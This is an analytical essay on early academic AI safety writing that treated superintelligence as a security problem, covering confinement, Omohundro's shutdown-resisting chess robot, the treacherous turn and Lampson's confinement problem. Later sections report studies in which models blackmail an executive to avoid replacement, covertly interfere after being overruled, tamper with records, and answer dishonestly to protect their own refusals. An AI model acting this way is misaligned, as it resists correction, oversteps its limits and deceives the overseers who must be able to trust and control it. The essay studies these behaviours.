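# Superintelligence as a Computer-Security Problem in Early Academic AI Safety Writing

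## Who treated AI as a security problem, and where they began

Between about 2010 and 2014, a handful of academic writers described a future artificial intelligence in the terms that computer security researchers use for an untrusted program. They asked how to confine it, monitor it and limit what it could pass to the outside world. Much of this work came from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who called the field AI safety engineering. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, three researchers at Oxford, wrote in similar terms. Many of the ideas came from older sources.

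*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a system able to do most intellectual tasks at about human level or above, and a *superintelligence* is an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Both were hypothetical. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined something like a superintelligence, an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good expected this machine to design a better one, which would design a better one still. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

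In their 2012 paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox thought the step from human level to well beyond it would probably be short, because an AI running on ordinary computers could add hardware and continue the software work that had brought it to human level. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, so a machine could count as superintelligent without consciousness or human feelings.

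### The chess robot that resists the off switch

The argument that an AI might be dangerous simply because it is effective came largely from Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist. Omohundro (2008) considered a robot built only to play chess and concluded that, unless its designers took great care, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other people's machines and gather resources regardless of whom it harmed. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later summarized the core of the argument, which is that a robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. He remarked that his nine-year-old nephew followed this logic easily, while very smart adults kept disputing it.

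The argument needs few assumptions. Suppose the robot's choices depend only on how many games it expects to win. It will win *g* more games if it stays on and none if it is shut down. It can block a shutdown with probability *p*, but trying uses time and energy that would have won it *c* games. Resisting therefore brings *pg* − *c* more wins on average than accepting the shutdown, so the robot resists whenever *pg* is greater than *c*, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people.

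*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture given in Memphis in March 2008, derives several other subgoals by the same reasoning. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so almost any system has a reason to acquire them. Better algorithms improve all later performance, so it also has a reason to improve itself. A chess robot reprogrammed to play checkers would win fewer chess games, so its present goal gives it a reason not to let anyone change that goal. Omohundro allowed three odd exceptions to this last point: a system's goal might refer to its own stored goal, the goal might take up so much memory that deleting parts of it is worthwhile, or the system might deter an opponent by visibly adopting a desire for revenge.

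Omohundro used economics to argue that we should expect a machine to have one consistent goal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel without ending up anywhere they like better, and other people can exploit these preferences for profit. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that never wastes resources this way must behave as if it were maximising the average value of some *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for inconsistent preferences in itself and remove them.

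The theorem does not by itself support Omohundro's conclusion, because it requires consistent choices but leaves open what the score measures. A consistent program could score only board positions and never consider its power switch, or it could score obedience to an operator above any number of games. Self-protection also requires a system to have goals about the world over time and to foresee how its own shutdown would affect them. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from Utrecht University, read Omohundro as describing AI that already existed, and disputed the argument. There was some basis for that reading, since he had told the Memphis audience that his claim covered every system discussed at their conference. But he had also limited it to "sufficiently powerful" systems, and no chess program of 2008 could represent being unplugged.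 The argument is best taken as a claim about what happens by default when designers build a capable planner and give it a simple goal.

The inequality also shows two ways people could intervene. They could add a lock or a guard, which lowers *p* or raises *c*, or they could change the robot's goal and therefore what counts as a win for it. Omohundro preferred to work on the goals. He imagined engineers using operating-system barriers to keep a program away from its own machine code, and predicted that an intelligent system would treat such barriers as problems to solve. He compared trying to block every route to whacking moles. His argument gave later writers their main reason to treat AI as a security problem, although he expected security measures to fail.

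### Adversaries, attack surfaces and three things to protect

Computer security starts from an *adversary*, a party assumed to be trying to defeat a protection, with stated aims and abilities. Most engineering deals instead with forces such as wind on a bridge, which don't search for weak points. Yudkowsky compared security directly with AI safety in *AI safety mindset*, a wiki entry last edited in 2017. He wrote that security has to deal with intelligent opponents who search creatively for any flaw, while AI safety has to deal with systems that may be smarter than their makers and may find unforeseen ways to optimise their objectives.

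Unlike a burglar, who wants to get past the lock, the chess robot only has a use for something on the other side. The subgoals argument makes this difference matter less to a defender, because a system with no hostility can still have reason to defeat an off switch, and a defender can plan for it as for an enemy. Yampolskiy and Fox described the desire to dominate others as a trait that evolution gave to humans and other animals, and they expected a badly designed superintelligence to destroy people as a side effect of using the same resources. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) called AI safety "at least partially" an adversarial field like cryptography. (The second author's name appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) A footnote added that an adversarial situation with a superintelligence was the last thing anyone wanted,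 but that people might have no choice.

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of points where an adversary could try to get in or get something out. An office network's attack surface includes the machines reachable from the internet and the employee who answers the telephone. The attack surface of an AI that only answers typed questions includes whoever reads the answers.

Security specialists usually try to protect three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the information, *integrity* that only authorised people can change it, and *availability* that the system works when its rightful users need it. These categories help separate worries that the AI literature tends to combine. A confined AI that passes messages out commits something like a breach of confidentiality, although its keepers care less about lost secrets than about what the messages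 might lead someone to do. An off switch that no longer works is a failure of availability. Yampolskiy's main technical challenge to his colleagues, described below, concerns integrity, because a safety mechanism has to survive while the system around it rewrites itself. Omohundro's robot is also concerned with integrity, but it protects its own utility function, and the intruders are the people who want to correct it.

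### From Drexler's sealed machines to the papers of 2012

The idea of confining an AI is older than the attempt to treat AI as a computer-security problem. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than humans so that people could study their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that also led to escape.

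Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than the masters, but not better. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" and supposes that a stronger kind, with a better mind as well as a faster one, would differ more profoundly. Speed gives the prisoner more time to compose each message, but the masters still read at their own pace and can decline to act, so the thought experiment makes escape plausible without proving it. A security engineer would have begun by analyzing the link between the prisoner and the masters, which Vinge did not do.

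For the next fifteen years the discussion went on mostly outside journals. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a founder of the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit devoted to the risks of advanced AI. He ran "AI-box" experiments to see whether a person playing the AI could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. Bostrom proposed an *Oracle AI*, which would act on the world only by answering questions. Yampolskiy cited a 2008 page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, for this proposal. There was also some conventional computer science. Diana Gordon (later Gordon-Spears) presented a paper at a 1998 machine-learning conference on keeping adaptive agents well behaved, and Yampolskiy credited it as early concrete work.

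The philosopher David Chalmers brought the topic into an academic journal in 2010 with a long essay on the *singularity*, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He proposed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people first keep AI systems inside simulated worlds. Yampolskiy presented his first paper on the topic at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki on 3–4 October 2011; the printed version is Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. His confinement paper, *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem*, came out in January 2012 in the same journal as Chalmers's essay. In it he tried to make "leakproofing" precise, drawing on a problem about running untrusted programs that the computer scientist Butler Lampson had posed in 1973. He claimed only that a better protocol might delay harm. Also in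 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of how to use and control an Oracle AI, and Yampolskiy and Fox expanded the Thessaloniki paper into a journal article.

Among these authors, only Yampolskiy has a clear record in security. The biography accompanying a 2013 interview with MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the Singularity Institute until that year) lists behavioural biometrics and digital forensics among his main interests. Behavioural biometrics identifies people by habits such as how they type, and digital forensics recovers evidence from computers. He had also helped to start "artimetrics", which tries to identify software agents and virtual-world avatars that may be disguising themselves. All of this work is adversarial, but it has more to do with identifying people and programs than with containing a hostile program,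 so he too was borrowing from colleagues on confinement.

The others came from fields further from computer security. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction. Armstrong trained in mathematics, Sandberg in computational neuroscience and Bostrom in philosophy. Yampolskiy and Fox's paper identifies Joshua Fox only as a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which doesn't establish that he was a security specialist. The Oxford group had no training in security, but they found its vocabulary natural once they had pictured a human guarding a clever machine. An earlier Oxford paper of Armstrong's, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, recommended adding layers of precautions and warned that people who consult an Oracle AI remain open to *social engineering*. In security, that term means getting past a protection by manipulating the people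 who operate it.

The Louisville and Oxford papers did not reach their agreement with the Singularity Institute independently, though. Yampolskiy had been a visiting fellow there. In his Thessaloniki paper, he suggested that the institute's advocacy might be one reason why AI safety had begun to appear in mainstream publications, and the institute issued a version of his article with Fox under its own name. Chalmers's essay, too, grew out of an invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. Yampolskiy did reach his own conclusions. In the 2013 interview, he told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, that every step towards the "Friendly AI" the institute hoped to build was impossible. But his premises were much less independent, since he got the forecast of an intelligence explosion, the subgoals argument and the idea of the box from the institute's circle or people close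 to it.

Security appealed to Yampolskiy partly for strategic reasons. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012), a survey printed directly after the Thessaloniki paper in the same volume, reviewed dozens of proposals, from banning fast processors to merging with the machines. He reported that researchers generally thought nobody could confine a superintelligence forever. He still judged restriction one of the approaches that mainstream science was most likely to accept, because work on network security, computer viruses and encryption was "well funded and highly publishable". He compared confinement to prison, which makes society safer even though some inmates escape. "Devoted enthusiasts" had carried the subject on blogs and forums, and he wanted it to join mainstream science. This motive doesn't discredit the borrowed concepts, but it makes their early popularity poor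 evidence that they fit.

### What AI safety engineering was meant to replace

The subtitle of the Thessaloniki paper is "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". *Machine ethics* was the established academic name for the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements. Yampolskiy complained that its literature was almost entirely philosophical and consisted mostly of quarrels over which morality to install, with Kantian, utilitarian and Jewish ethics among the candidates. He argued that no choice could satisfy everyone, because moral norms differ between people. He also objected to using human conduct as the standard. People do wrong fairly often, so a machine that behaved only as morally as they do would sometimes do wrong too, and designers should not accept that in a product.

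In the MIRI interview, he also argued that people who hand moral decisions to machines could not take the power back and would have no way to reward or punish a machine that judged badly. Safety engineers would treat an AI as a manufacturer treats a product, by checking whether it meets its formal specification. His example was a military drone, which makes an ethical decision if it chooses whom to shoot, but not if it finds possible targets and leaves the choice to a person.

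The first objection loses some force because it also applies to "safe" and "law-abiding", the qualities he wanted instead. People disagree about what counts as harm and whose law applies, too. The engineering approach still demands less, because it can specify a few outcomes to prevent, as a building code does, without settling the whole of ethics. It is less clear whether a short list of that kind would be enough for a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy's own position on this changed quickly. In the Thessaloniki paper he quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson, who held that people should care less about robots' values than about whether the robots respect a shared law. A year later he and Fox called Hanson's extension of this view to superhuman machines incorrect, at least for machines whose minds do not resemble ours. An AI far stronger than the state could evade monitoring and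 resist punishment, and it would need nothing that people could offer in trade.

Only one of the three parts of the new field's programme, confinement, came from computer security. Yampolskiy presented it as a computer-security challenge with its own definition of escape. The second part, which he called the grand challenge, belongs to software verification. If an AI can design its successor as well as a human engineer could, its safety mechanism must still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement, and ideally each generation would supply a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He conceded that some people thought this impossible, since a single bug, or a short circuit after the design was finished, could void the guarantee. He took the third part from medicine. Review boards like those that examine experiments on patients would review AI research proposals, allow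 narrow projects such as mail sorting, and restrict or ban work that might lead to AGI, with an exception for research on safety measures.

### The claim to have coined "AI safety"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker state that Yampolskiy coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" and its shorthand, "AI Safety", in 2010. They acknowledge that someone may have used the phrase informally before, but write that, to the best of their knowledge, he was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and the one who made it popular. In a footnote, they add that M. Rodd published an article called "Safe AI—is this possible?" in an engineering journal in 1995.

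He appears to have coined the longer name, "AI Safety Engineering". The Thessaloniki paper introduces it as the term for a new field, and the 2016 paper cites no earlier use by anyone else. The 2010 date is less certain, because the 2016 paper gives no evidence for it and the earliest publication it lists is the conference paper of October 2011.

It is harder to say who coined the short name. Rodd's title has the same two ideas in the opposite order, so on a strict reading it doesn't disprove the claim about the phrase, but it shows that an engineering journal had published on whether AI could be made safe fifteen years before 2010. The Thessaloniki paper also counts against the claim. It introduces the long name as new, then two sentences later refers to "AI safety research" as something that already exists and has common themes. The companion survey contains nearly the same sentence about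 keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware, but attributes the common theme to "singularity discussion forums". Comparing the two versions shows that the same forum discussion had been given an academic name.

As evidence that the term "AI safety" became popular, the 2016 paper cites eleven web pages that use it. Those with a date in the address are all from 2014 or later. One of the pages, MIRI (2014), uses the full phrase "AI safety engineering", so Yampolskiy probably influenced it. The other pages show that the name had spread, but not that it spread from him, since different people could easily have combined two such ordinary words independently.

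## Superintelligence as malware or as a hostile insider

Early academic papers on AI safety compared a future superintelligence to both a computer virus and a dishonest employee. They often switched between the two comparisons without comment, although security teams prepare differently for each threat.

*Malware* is software written to do harm. A virus copies itself into other programs, a worm spreads across a network without help, and a Trojan horse is disguised as something useful so that people will install it. Each carries out its programmer's intent. An *insider threat* is the risk that someone with legitimate access to a system will misuse it, as when a payroll clerk steals by paying a salary to an invented employee. The clerk doesn't need to break in and acts on their own intent.

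Malware carries out its author's intentions, whereas a hostile insider acts on their own. Access alone doesn't distinguish them, because the victim of a Trojan horse also lets it in. The difference in intention affects the defence. Defenders try to keep malware out and delete any they find, losing nothing of value. A company needs someone to run the payroll, so it guards against hostile insiders by limiting what each clerk can reach, asking a second person to approve payments and keeping records.

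A superintelligence built by well-meaning researchers doesn't quite fit either definition. Its builders give it access, as an employer does. They also give it its goals, as the author of a virus does, but they don't want it to cause harm. *Insider* is the closer word, and recent writers have adopted it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an AI that acts against people's wishes because training gave it the wrong goals. The survey compares such an AI to an employee who believes in a slightly wrong version of what the organisation wants, and who does good work until an unusual situation exposes the error. Unlike the payroll clerk, who knows the money belongs to someone else, this employee doesn't realise they are doing anything wrong.

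### From hazardous software to the Safe Human Problem

Yampolskiy's 2012 confinement paper started from malware, grouping viruses, spyware, Trojan horses and worms as "Hazardous Software", and then imagined an "Artificially Intelligent Virus". Yampolskiy expected such a program to pose risks that no existing malware did. He reprinted the passage in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015).

The passage is about programs written to do harm, but the paper goes on to discuss confining a superintelligence that researchers want to consult. It treats the superintelligence as able to get through defences like a virus, but without a malicious author. Press coverage did the same. HotAir's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), which reposted part of a news story, listed measures such as cutting the internet connection and slowing the processor,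 and explained that they treat the AI as an especially smart virus. Gizmodo Australia instead compared the AI with Kevin Mitnick, a hacker known for talking people into giving him access. Yampolskiy's prediction in that article, that the software would discover new ways to attack and would manipulate people, fits Mitnick better than a virus.

Yampolskiy's earlier work on software agents addressed a different problem, how to identify which agent is acting. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2008), in *Behavioral biometrics for verification and recognition of malicious software agents*, took statistical methods they had developed to recognise people by their behaviour and applied them to programs. Their experiments suggested that these methods could both verify that an agent is the one it is supposed to be and recognise an agent from a set of known ones. *Artimetrics* (Yampolskiy and Gavrilova, 2012)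 uses its title as the name for the field of identifying, classifying and authenticating robots, software and virtual-world characters. Live Science's *Virtual Sleuths to Unmask Online Villains* mentions poker strategy and an avatar's appearance as possible clues, along with early work on chatbots' vocabulary. Yampolskiy told the site that the tools were still experimental.

Artimetrics checks the identity of programs, and it has the same limits as an identity check on staff. A fingerprint reader at an office door stops a stranger with a stolen badge but admits a dishonest clerk. The keepers of a confined superintelligence already know which system they are dealing with, so confirming its identity adds little. A behavioural profile might still alert them if the system began to act differently, unless it could imitate its earlier habits, as a superintelligence presumably could.

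By 2016 Yampolskiy was comparing the AI with a person outright. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker proposed to reduce the problem of making an AGI safe to that of making a particular human safe, which they named the Safe Human Problem. In computer science, to *reduce* problem A to problem B is to show that any solution to B would also give a solution to A. They justified the step by pointing out that both problems concern an agent of at least human intelligence that can affect its surroundings and that we would like to control, and they left the formal proof aside. They then observed that thousands of years of education, law, religion, punishment and love have not produced a reliably safe human. (A footnote wonders whether anyone could guarantee the safety of a pit bull.)

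The reduction runs in the wrong direction to support the pessimistic conclusion Yampolskiy and Spellchecker drew from it. If a method for making humans safe would also make AGI safe, then our failure with humans rules out one way to make AGI safe, but not any others. To show that AGI safety is at least as hard as human safety, they would have to prove the converse, that anyone who could make an AGI safe could also make a human safe. This seems unlikely, because engineers can copy a program, run it a thousand times in the same situation and edit it between runs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker anticipated this objection and replied that changing a person's DNA is just as possible in theory, but nobody can quickly rerun an edited person to test the change.

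One of their observations, which doesn't depend on the reduction, is that people already have human values and still lie, steal and kill, roughly in proportion to what they can get away with. The worst cases are dictators, whom nobody can check. An AI that had learned human values perfectly might therefore still be dangerous if it had no equals. This is a concern about how far to trust an insider with power, not about hostile code.

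### The argument for assuming hostility

The papers of 2012 to 2016 contain the parts of an argument for treating a superintelligence as an adversary, although none of them sets it out in order. It goes roughly like this:

1. The AI's goals may be wrong.
2. Wrong goals would give it reasons to resist correction.
3. It would be able to act on those reasons.
4. People could not verify its goodwill.
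5. So they should design its surroundings as if it were an adversary.

**The goals may be wrong.** Yampolskiy and Fox pointed to AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which works with any reward function. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee good goals, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals favour human welfare. One objection is that designers don't choose goals at random. Engineers build bridges even though most possible arrangements of steel aren't bridges. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper mentions a similar complaint from critics of the field, who said that the supposed dangers depend on how someone implements the system and might never appear. Yampolskiy and Fox answer that goals that are slightly wrong can be as bad as goals that are very wrong. People value many things at once, and a machine that maximised only happiness might keep everyone passively wired to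 a source of pleasure. This makes it reasonable to say that the goals may be wrong, which is enough for the argument, but it doesn't show that they probably will be.

**Wrong goals give reasons to resist.** This premise repeats the subgoals argument that a machine with a bad goal would protect it, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist being reprogrammed to play checkers. But an agent might also want its mistakes corrected, as a conscientious employee does. Yampolskiy and Fox allowed for this exception, and by 2015 Yampolskiy listed *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction, among the things designers would have to build in. A fair reply is that designers might get that wrong too, but then the first two premises aren't independent, because designers who got the goals right, including the wish to be corrected, would defeat both.

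Yampolskiy and Fox assumed that the AI could act on its reasons because they defined a superintelligence as much more powerful than people. Critics can object that intelligence is not power, since a machine that can communicate only through typed text may reason brilliantly and change nothing until someone acts on its answers. The usual reply is that someone will, because people would build such a machine only to use its answers.

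In computer security, defenders specify what an adversary can do. If the AI's abilities have no limit, every design fails. The argument works only if the AI is strong enough to be dangerous but weak enough for precautions to matter.

**People could not verify a superintelligence's goodwill.** Yampolskiy and Fox considered that an AI might show people its source code, or even prove its benevolence mathematically, but argued that such signs would do more harm than good if the AI could fake them better than people could check them. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker added that good goals might not last, since some people brought up to serve God later lose their faith. Employers can't verify an employee's goodwill either and rely on references and a record of good work, but a good record means little if the AI gains by waiting. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper describes an AI that passes every test for years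 before it acts, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". The 2026 survey goes further and holds that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because such an agent by definition behaves well when tested. Since this follows from the definition, it doesn't show how many systems are like this.

Designing safeguards as if a superintelligence were an adversary is therefore a policy that can be right even if the AI is probably harmless. A bank can likewise require two people to open the vault without accusing either of theft. Precautions are worth having when *hrL* is greater than *k*, where *h* is the probability that the AI will work against its keepers, *L* is the loss if it does so unguarded, *r* is the share of that loss the precautions would prevent, and *k* is their cost. If the chance of hostility is one in a hundred and precautions would prevent half the loss,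 they are worth having whenever the loss is more than 200 times their cost.

Doubts about the first two premises lower *h*, but they would have to lower it almost to zero to undermine the case for the policy. That case is more vulnerable to a low *r*. A more capable AI could do more damage, which raises *L*, but it could also get past more precautions, which lowers *r*. The case for treating an AI as an adversary is therefore strongest for systems that are dangerous but still fallible, and weaker for the superintelligence that the early papers had in mind.

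### A bug, an indifferent agent and a malicious one

Bugs are the easiest case. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier describes them as mistakes in specification or programming, and notes that modern applications often contain hundreds or thousands, most of which nobody ever notices. Some bugs open security holes, but a bug has no aim, so it won't try to get around a programmer's fix. The right response is to test and repair the software, and suspecting it of hostile intent doesn't help.

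An AI model's mistake can easily look like misconduct. According to the Brazilian news report *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (Exame, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up examples of using web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. The message went to spam. A human who did this might face charges, but the gap in the instructions is enough to explain the model's action.

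The distinction is harder to make when the mistake is in the goal. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list a program that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its target, and another that paused a game to avoid losing. Both programs did well on what their reward measured, but their programmers had made a mistake in choosing what to measure.

With enough ability, such a program becomes the indifferent agent, which uses up what people need because its goal makes no exception for them. It has no malicious author, but like the chess robot, it would act as an adversary wherever a lock is in its way, though not elsewhere. An indifferent agent takes the easiest route to its goal, so it will switch to a harmless route if defenders can make that route easier than the harmful one, whereas an enemy would accept extra difficulty to do harm. The insider comparison also fails in one important respect,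 because an employer's hold over the payroll clerk depends on the clerk needing the job.

Only the malicious agent is hostile in the ordinary sense. If a person built it to kill, it is malware, however intelligent it is, and Yampolskiy considered this the most dangerous kind of AI. A malicious agent could also arise by accident, and his example is a hardware fault that flips the single bit on which a system's friendliness depends. That agent is closer to an insider, because it has no malicious author and already has legitimate access. He thought the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely path to a dangerous AI. Apart from deliberate misuse, then, hostility accurately describes only the rarest case in this literature, though it is a useful approximation for the indifferent agent.

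### Language models as insider threats

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how language models could become insider threats. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the main scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was about to replace it, and also learned a secret the executive wanted to keep. The researchers counted how often the models resorted to blackmail.

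Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, which has the same title as the study, reproduces rates for five models, each based on 100 runs: 96% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, where the model could cause the executive's death, the rates for ten models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1. For this scenario, the researchers left out any model that took the same action more than 1% of the time when it had no reason to cause the death.

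The researchers said that the scenarios were artificial. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes them as saying that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and calling the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". They also suspected that putting all the important facts close together had prompted the models to use them. At the time, they knew of no case of this behavior in real use. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test.

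Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, made the objection more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues argued that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal and pushed the model towards the unethical one, so it revealed little about how often a model would resort to blackmail in other situations. They also objected to calling a model "willing" to do harm, since an actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown any wish to hurt anyone.

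The objection from Summerfield and colleagues also affects whether these models count as insiders. In some of the experiments, the prompt gave the model its goal, such as serving American interests. A model that pursues an assigned goal by the only available means may simply be following instructions. In that case, the intent came from the people who wrote the scenario, and the model was closer to malware than to a disloyal employee. They suggested testing the same conflict of instructions with a harmless story, such as one about which dessert to recommend.

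The objection is serious for anyone using the study to predict that AI systems will turn on their operators, because a 96% rate in a scenario with two options can't be used as a forecast. It matters much less to the case for precautions, because even one failure in a contrived test can reveal a weakness that needs attention, as when someone tests a building's locks by staging a break-in.

### What the 2026 studies added

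*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in Anthropic's models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice at using tools to carry out tasks. In the unfamiliar setting, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

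The remedies fit this explanation. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced the average rate across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

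These results count against the view that hostility follows from intelligence and a goal. They also suggest a risk of the adversarial framing that nobody considered in 2012. Palat reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Writing about AI as an enemy may slightly raise *h*, the chance that it acts like one. But academic papers are a tiny share of that text, and science fiction is a more likely influence.

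The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped resorting to blackmail in the test, and that Anthropic still regarded the problem as open. That caution is justified because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Sonnet 4.5 may also have detected that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of detecting a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

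Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misconduct in newer models. They separated *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, in which it acts on a motive of its own against the user's instructions. This resembles the old distinction between malware and insiders, except that in harmful compliance the harmful intent is the user's, whereas in malware it is the program author's. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model and used another model to classify the results.

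In a compliance scenario, a company founder wanted help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some of its other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without permission. Because the same model helped the founder in some runs and acted against the founder in others, the comparison to a hostile insider may suit particular actions better than whole systems.

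Another scenario placed each model in an AI laboratory that had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment on a different model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs. The models' stated reason was the welfare of another AI, and their behaviour doesn't look like hatred of people or indifference to them. The nearest human parallel is an employee who breaks the rules on a matter of conscience, and who still needs supervision because sincere people can be wrong.

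These failure rates are easy to misread. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a low rate might only mean that they hadn't found the scenarios in which that model fails. The sample was also small. By the statistical method they used, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 16%. In addition, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output in 12 of its 20 runs included a remark that the situation might be a test.

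One of their experiments addresses the complaint about missing controls. Models were shown another model that had refused an order on ethical grounds and had to judge whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When told that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4% of 90 attempts. It answered wrongly in 3.3% when the prompt reversed that consequence. The cases and the question were the same, so the stated consequence must account for most of the difference. GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in only 11.1% of attempts under the first prompt, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, so it is unfair to compare companies on these results.

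Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. InfoCom's *Αυξημένα περιστατικά παραπλανητικής συμπεριφοράς από τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study of nearly 700 incidents in which AI systems ignored instructions, got around safeguards or deceived people. The researchers drew on interactions that users had posted on X and found a fivefold increase in incidents between October and March. The increase doesn't show that the average system had become less trustworthy, because people tend to post the strange cases and many more of them may have been using AI agents by March. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who led the study, compared the present models to unreliable junior employees and worried about what would happen when they became more capable.

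## The confinement problem and the human who reads the answers

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run a rented program, which he called the *service*, without letting it pass anything to its owner. For example, a company might have to give all its private accounts to a tax program whose code it may not inspect. Many users often shared one machine at the time, and operating systems could already stop a service from opening files that the customer hadn't offered it. The service could still harm the customer in two ways, by doing the job badly or by leaking the accounts.

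Lampson's *confinement problem* is how to run a program so that it can't transmit information to any other program except its caller. He excluded programs that do their work incorrectly, because he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and because a customer with wrong tax figures can at least produce them when asking for a refund. A leak, by contrast, usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted a method that would prevent leaks from every program, including one written to defeat it, even if some programs might stop working under confinement.

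### Lampson's conditions

A confined program must be *memoryless*, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could store the accounts today and give them to its owner when the owner calls it tomorrow.

*Total isolation* goes further and forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this was enough to ensure confinement but "quite impractical". A program can do very little without calling the supervisor, the part of the operating system that opens files and shares out the processor. Even a program that makes no requests needs the supervisor to give it processor time, and other users may be able to notice the effects. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, a review of forty years of work on the subject, wrote that strict isolation would require a program that needs no processor, storage or network and returns no results.

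So Lampson relaxed the rule. If a confined program calls a second program, the customer can confine that one too, so that nothing leaks through it. This doesn't work for the supervisor, which has to serve everybody, but the customer might have grounds to trust it. The resulting rule, *transitivity*, is that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined. "Trusted" here means only that the customer believes the supervisor won't leak the data or help a confined program leak it. To make the supervisor deserve that trust, its programmers would have to list every path by which information might get out and block each one. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

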